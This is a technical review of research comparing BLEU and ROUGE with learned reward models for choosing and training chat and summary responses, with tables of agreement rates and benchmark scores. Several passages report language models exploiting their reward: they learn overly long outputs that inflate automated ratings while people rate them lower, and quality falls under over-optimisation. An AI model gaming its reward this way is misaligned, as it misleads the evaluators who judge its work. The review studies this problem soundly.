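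Word overlap still takes much less compute than a reward model, and anyone can see which n-grams produced a score. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) acknowledges BLEU's limits, especially for high-quality translations, but uses it because it gives useful signals and allows comparison with two decades of earlier results.

Metrics such as COMET can't simply replace BLEU for choosing chat responses, because they were trained on ratings of translations. To build a similar metric for advice or explanations, a developer would have to collect human judgements of such responses and train a model on them. That model would be a reward model that also takes a reference response as input.

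## Reward models and overlap metrics compared on the same tasks

Researchers can compare a reward model with BLEU or ROUGE by ranking the same responses with each, or by training the same model once with each. Two studies of summarisation, from 2019 and 2020, found that reward models were much better. Two studies from 2025, on chat responses and long answers, had more mixed results, and in one, BLEU performed nearly as well as a strong reward model.

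### Ratings of 2,500 news summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used ratings that other researchers had collected for summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article had five summaries, four by summarisation systems and one by a person. Five crowdworkers rated each summary from −1 to 1.

Böhm and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model that takes the article and the summary as input, but no reference summary. They trained it on pairs of summaries with the Bradley-Terry loss. They represented the text with embeddings from BERT, an early Google language model, and left BERT's weights unchanged, partly because 2,500 summaries were too few to adapt them.

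A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of its group of five. In the table, precision is the share of the summaries a scorer marked as good that people also rated good.

| Scorer | Rank correlation with ratings | Precision on good summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| BLEU, up to 4-grams | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings to the reference | 0.31 | 0.44 |
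| Reward model with an older network instead of BERT | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Reward model with BERT | 0.51 | 0.56 |

More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE and BLEU scores were not good. The table also shows that the reward model needed both BERT embeddings and the ratings to reach a rank correlation of 0.51. BERT embeddings without the ratings did no better than BLEU on this measure, and neither did the ratings with an older network.

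The 2,500 summaries include the references, which get a perfect overlap score regardless of how people rated them. This may have lowered the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE.

Böhm and colleagues then took an existing system that picks sentences from an article and rewords them, and trained it by reinforcement learning with their reward model instead of ROUGE. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, and the new version got the higher rating on 75% of the articles, against 15% for the original. Its ROUGE-L score fell from 38.5 to 37.5, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have kept the original, which people rated lower. The original also wrote six summaries with redundant sentences, against two for the new version.

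Length probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers stopped the new version at about the length of the original's output. But 20 articles is a small sample.

### Selecting from up to 2,048 candidates

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested selection directly, so their experiment is the closest to the choice a developer faces. At OpenAI, they used Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters, which served as references. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries and trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

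Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, on responses from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters. They selected responses using ROUGE and each of three reward models, then had people judge the selections. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and seemed to fall much faster afterwards. One of the reward models was an earlier version trained on about three quarters of the data, and it still beat ROUGE.

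They also measured each scorer's human agreement rate, the share of pairs in which it prefers the summary that people preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same temperature, as candidates do in best-of-n. The table gives the rates in percent. The "longer" column is for a rule that always picks the longer summary, and the last column shows how often a second labeller agreed with the first.

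| Source of the summaries | ROUGE | Longer | Reward model, 6.7B | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, 1.3B | 57.7 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned model, 6.7B | 56.9 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| The 6.7B model after reinforcement learning | 49.9 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| News articles, fine-tuned 6.7B model | 55.2 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on the fine-tuned models' summaries, which for the larger model was no better than picking the longer summary. On summaries from the improved model, ROUGE did no better than chance. The larger reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time, but the smaller one fell to 57.4%, barely better than picking the longer summary.

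Labellers also agreed less with one another on the improved model's summaries, so these pairs were harder to judge. That explains part of the fall for every scorer, but not why ROUGE lost all of its small advantage over chance while the larger reward model still agreed with a labeller about as often as a second labeller did.

The reward models were biased toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often the reward model and other people preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%. An appendix table gives 76.2% and 66.0% for the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time, about as often as people did. A developer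 who selects responses with this reward model will therefore sometimes keep the longer of two candidates when people would choose the shorter.

The policy trained with the reward model wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered its win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of comparisons. Most of its advantage therefore didn't come from length.

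### BLEU on votes from Chatbot Arena

Five years later, Chang and colleagues reported a much better result for BLEU. They took a random sample of votes, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two language models and choose the better response. None of the prompts had a reference response, so the researchers asked nine language models to write some and kept the 889 prompts that all nine had answered.

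| Scorer | Human agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| Longer response | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27B | 77.6 |

Chang and colleagues give 75.6% for the larger reward model in their introduction, which would put it below the smaller one, and they don't explain the discrepancy. BLEU with five references came within 3.4 points of the larger model on either figure. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the sample is large enough to show that BLEU beat the length rule but too small to rank the top three.

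How well BLEU agreed with people depended heavily on which model wrote the references. With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was over 72%, but with references by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, BLEU did worse than the length rule. BLEU also agreed with people less as the difference in length between references and responses grew. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suspect that a very long reference adds so many unmatched n-grams that both responses get similar scores.

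ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when each used a single reference written by Claude, so the difference from the older studies is not due to an advantage of BLEU over ROUGE.

The researchers compared types of request using a larger set of 18,219 pairs and one reference by Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can have little text in common. If the reference ends with "x = 1/2", a candidate that ends with "x = 0.5" gets no credit for having the equivalent answer.

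Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, gave higher agreement than either alone. One would expect this if the two make partly different mistakes. A reward model can give too high a score to a fluent response with a wrong number in it, and BLEU is more likely to penalize the error if the reference has the right number.

### BLEU as a reward in training

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward in one run, which they call BLEUBERI, and the 8-billion-parameter reward model in another. The model wrote a group of eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the references and trained the two Qwen models with random rewards.

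The table gives each model's average score on four benchmarks: MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench. ArenaHard consists of difficult user requests, and WildBench consists of complex ones. A language model judged all the responses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
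| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Using BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better, but all the methods were within two points of each other. The Llama model had already been fine-tuned on 50,000 prompts and references, which may have left less to gain.

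The small gap on Qwen2.5-7B comes entirely from MT-Bench, where the reward model beat BLEU by 76.8 to 70.8. BLEU was slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks together. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so the reward model's lead there is less certain than its size suggests.

The last row of the table weakens the case for BLEU. One pass of fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than one pass of GRPO, so Chang and colleagues also ran fine-tuning for the same 1,250 steps, or about nine passes. This longer fine-tuning on the references beat BLEU by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 3.9 on Qwen2.5-3B, and tied with it on Llama. They note that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, but fine-tuning doesn't require the model to generate eight responses per prompt, so a developer with good references would probably try it first.

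The results of BLEU training also depended on the choice of prompts. The 5,000 prompts were those on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores, from a pool of 50,000, most of them writing tasks. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU training reached 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, below the starting model's score. The reward model was less sensitive to the choice of prompts on the Qwen models. When it was used with the prompts it scored lowest, its average on Qwen2.5-7B was 45.8, almost the same as before, but on Llama the same change lowered its average from 31.6 to 27.8.

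All of this concerns BLEU as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing target responses before training. A scorer's mistakes affect the two uses differently, so BLEU could be good enough for one but not the other. Chang and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on the candidates with the highest BLEU scores.

### Factuality and human judgement

Chang and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with BLEU was at least as factual as the others, even though BLEU does not check facts. They measured factuality with VeriScore, which automatically extracts the claims in a response and searches the web for support. VeriScore combines precision, the share of claims with support, and recall, which rises with the number of supported claims up to a number typical for the dataset.

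| Questions | Fine-tuning, one pass | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (recent facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

Choosing responses with BLEU gave the highest precision on all three sets, so its scores don't come merely from responses making more claims. A plausible reason is that candidates score higher on BLEU when their names, dates and numbers match the reference.

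However, VeriScore doesn't test whether a response answers the question. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave a Japanese woman's name and birth date and described her as still alive. VeriScore found no support for the birth date or for her being alive, which were the claims that mattered most. It marked only three of the response's 19 claims as unsupported, because the rest included safe statements, such as that she had lived through both world wars.

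Two of the paper's co-authors also compared responses from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. They didn't know which model had written which response and hadn't seen any outputs before. Chang and colleagues report that one annotator judged the BLEU response at least as good in 67.5% of comparisons, and the other in 52.5%.

These rates count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the reward model's response in the remaining 47.5% of judgements, so if more than 5% were ties, the reward model won more often than BLEU. Ties were common, since both annotators had a clear preference on only 63 of the 120 prompts, and they agreed only moderately on those. The evaluation is consistent with the two models being about equally good, but it couldn't have detected a small difference.

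### ROUGE as a reward for long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about overlap metrics in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Yapei Chang is also an author of *BLEUBERI*. The researchers again used GRPO, training instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on questions and instructions that call for long answers.

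The study compared four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and PrefBERT, which the study introduced. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters. It reads a response together with a reference and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. It was trained on about 19,000 rated answers.

GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated a sample covering 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote each response. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

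| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the model trained with the reward model level with the PrefBERT model at the top, while people rated it well below the ROUGE model and below the starting model. Longer responses had scored higher during training, so the model learned to write more, and by step 60 its responses were reaching the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 probably favors longer responses too. This is an extreme case of the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues had measured, and it shows that a reward model can do worse than ROUGE if nothing limits that bias.

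Training with a reward model doesn't always lead to longer responses. Chang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote shorter responses after training with the reward model (554 tokens) than after training with BLEU (686 tokens). They used a different reward model and limited responses to 512 tokens during training.

Training with ROUGE made the 3-billion-parameter model slightly worse according to GPT-4 and slightly better according to people. The smaller model has only GPT-4 ratings, which fell from 3.21 to 2.62. Li and colleagues also found that models trained with ROUGE or BERTScore tended to give generic answers, such as defining each item in a list when the user had asked for the items to be sorted into categories.

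The human evaluation supports PrefBERT less strongly than its developers claim. PrefBERT led ROUGE by 0.05 points when raters scored the responses, and the two were nearly level when raters ranked the responses instead. The published averages also contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for reward models. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with a reward model scored about 13 points higher on chat and creative writing than the BLEU-trained version that Chang and colleagues released. But the two models came from different projects, and differences in their training data and methods may account for much of the gap. When Chang and colleagues held these constant and used the same base model, the two rewards produced scores within a point of each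 other. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) applies reference-based rewards to open-ended writing.

### Why the results differ

The older studies found overlap metrics barely useful, while Chang and colleagues found BLEU almost as good as a reward model. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, but researchers have tested only some of them directly, and only within a single study.

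Chang and colleagues tested how the quality of references affects overlap metrics' agreement with people by changing only the model that wrote the references. Agreement ranged from 60.9% to over 72% with one reference and reached 74.2% with five. The references in the older studies varied in quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated the first three sentences of a news article 6.23 out of 7 on average and the reference summary only 5.54. Some of those reference summaries left out a key point, and others contained information that wasn't in the article.

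The effect on training is less clear. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on references from five models. It scored almost the same with references by Llama-3.1-8B (41.9) as with references by Claude (42.4). Gemini's long references gave 34.6, hardly better than no training. The references that came with the dataset, about half of them written by people, gave the highest score, 45.3. The correlation between a reference model's agreement rate and the score after training on its references was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with only five models it could easily be chance.

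It is reasonable to infer that better references would have made ROUGE work well on Reddit summaries, but nobody has repeated that experiment with references written by a strong model.

Pairs are easier to rank in Chatbot Arena, where the two responses usually come from different models, so a scorer gets credit for recognising the better model. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from one model, which is harder. If a scorer ranks 70% of pairs correctly, halving the differences in quality would lower this to 61%, assuming that the differences and the scorer's errors are normally distributed and the errors stay the same size.

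The length rule offers a rough check on how much this matters. It scored 65.1% on Chatbot Arena and about 54% to 57% on the Reddit summaries, so the Arena pairs seem easier for a crude scorer, although the narrow limits on summary length also made the rule less useful on Reddit. BLEU beat the length rule by 9 points in Chatbot Arena, while ROUGE beat it by at most 3 points on Reddit. The reward models beat the length rule by about 12 points in Chatbot Arena. On Reddit, the larger reward model beat it by 13 to 16 points on the fine-tuned models' summaries and by 6.5 on the improved model's. If easier pairs were the whole explanation, the reward models' lead should also have been larger in Chatbot Arena than on the fine-tuned models' summaries, but it wasn't. This calculation compares different tasks and different reward models, so it is only suggestive. None of these studies ran a direct test,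 which would measure BLEU's agreement with people on candidates from a single model, with strong references.

This may be the most important difference for a developer, because candidates for fine-tuning come from one model. The 74.2% from Chatbot Arena probably overestimates how often BLEU would rank them correctly.

Stiennon and colleagues varied n, the number of responses sampled in best-of-n selection, and found that as n grew, the responses chosen by ROUGE got worse sooner than those chosen by the reward models. At n = 2,048, best-of-n has a KL divergence of up to 6.6 nats from the original policy. Chang and colleagues made a single pass over 5,000 prompts and didn't report how far the policy moved, so they may have optimised less and stopped before BLEU's errors began to dominate.

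The paper's own figures hint that longer training with BLEU might have worsened the results. Trained on the 1,000 hardest prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 with BLEU and 44.1 with the reward model. With 5,000 prompts, the BLEU score fell to 44.6 and the reward model score rose to 45.9. But the larger set also contained easier prompts, which suit BLEU less, and changes of a point or two may be noise. Over-optimisation has been observed when ROUGE is used to select responses, but it is a guess that longer training with BLEU would have the same effect.

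Over-optimisation can't explain why ROUGE did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments. The ROUGE reward rose by only 0.05 during the whole run, so the policy had hardly optimised it.

An overlap metric rewards closeness to the reference, so it can help a weak model but hold back one that already writes better responses than the references. Suppose the reference has a quality of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the metric gives a higher score to whichever candidate is closer to 6. It then picks the better of two candidates with qualities 4 and 5, but the worse of two with qualities 7 and 9. Real responses differ in many more ways than this single scale captures.

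Plain fine-tuning on the references shows whether they are better or worse than a model's own responses, because imitating worse responses should make the model worse. Chang and colleagues started from base models, and one pass of fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.3 to 40.0. Li and colleagues started from chat models, and many of their references were casual answers from Reddit or came from an older OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on them lowered the GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59. BLEU helped in Chang and colleagues' experiments, while ROUGE helped little or not at all in Li and colleagues'.

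The results on Reddit summaries also fit this explanation. ROUGE agreed with labellers slightly more often than chance on summaries from the fine-tuned models, but no more often than chance on summaries from the improved model, which people preferred to the references. However, the explanation is an inference from three studies that also differ in other ways. No experiment has changed only the strength of the policy while keeping the references and the difficulty of the pairs the same.

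It also doesn't explain why ROUGE peaked early in best-of-n. The model that wrote the candidates had 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred summaries from even a fine-tuned model ten times its size to the references only 43% of the time. Its summaries therefore still had room to improve towards the references. Weak references and the difficulty of ranking one model's candidates are better explanations.

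### What BLEU saves

Chang and colleagues measured how long each scorer took to score one response at a time. SacreBLEU, the faster of two BLEU programs, took 0.8 milliseconds, and the one they used in training took 4.8. The 8-billion-parameter reward model took 39 milliseconds and the 27-billion-parameter one took 73. The claim that BLEU is 48 times faster compares SacreBLEU with the smaller reward model. The BLEU program used in training was about 8 times faster than that model.

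A developer with 10,000 prompts and 16 candidate responses to each would need about two minutes to score them with SacreBLEU, an hour and three quarters with the smaller reward model, and three and a quarter hours with the larger one. Scoring many responses in parallel would shorten the reward models' times. The developer must first generate the 160,000 responses, which takes the same time whichever scorer is used.

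BLEU's main expense is the references. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude to answer their pool of 50,000 prompts, or about half a cent per prompt, and $352 for references by four commercial models, one of which was free at the time. They trained on only 5,000 of the prompts, but they needed references for the whole pool to find the hardest ones, where BLEU worked best. These sums are small compared with the thousands of hours of labelling behind the reward models of Stiennon and colleagues, but a developer who downloads an existing reward model doesn't have to pay for references or labelling.

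A reward model can also slow reinforcement learning by training the policy to write long responses, a delay that the time per score doesn't include. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this made training the 3-billion-parameter model take 10 hours longer with the reward model than with the other rewards.
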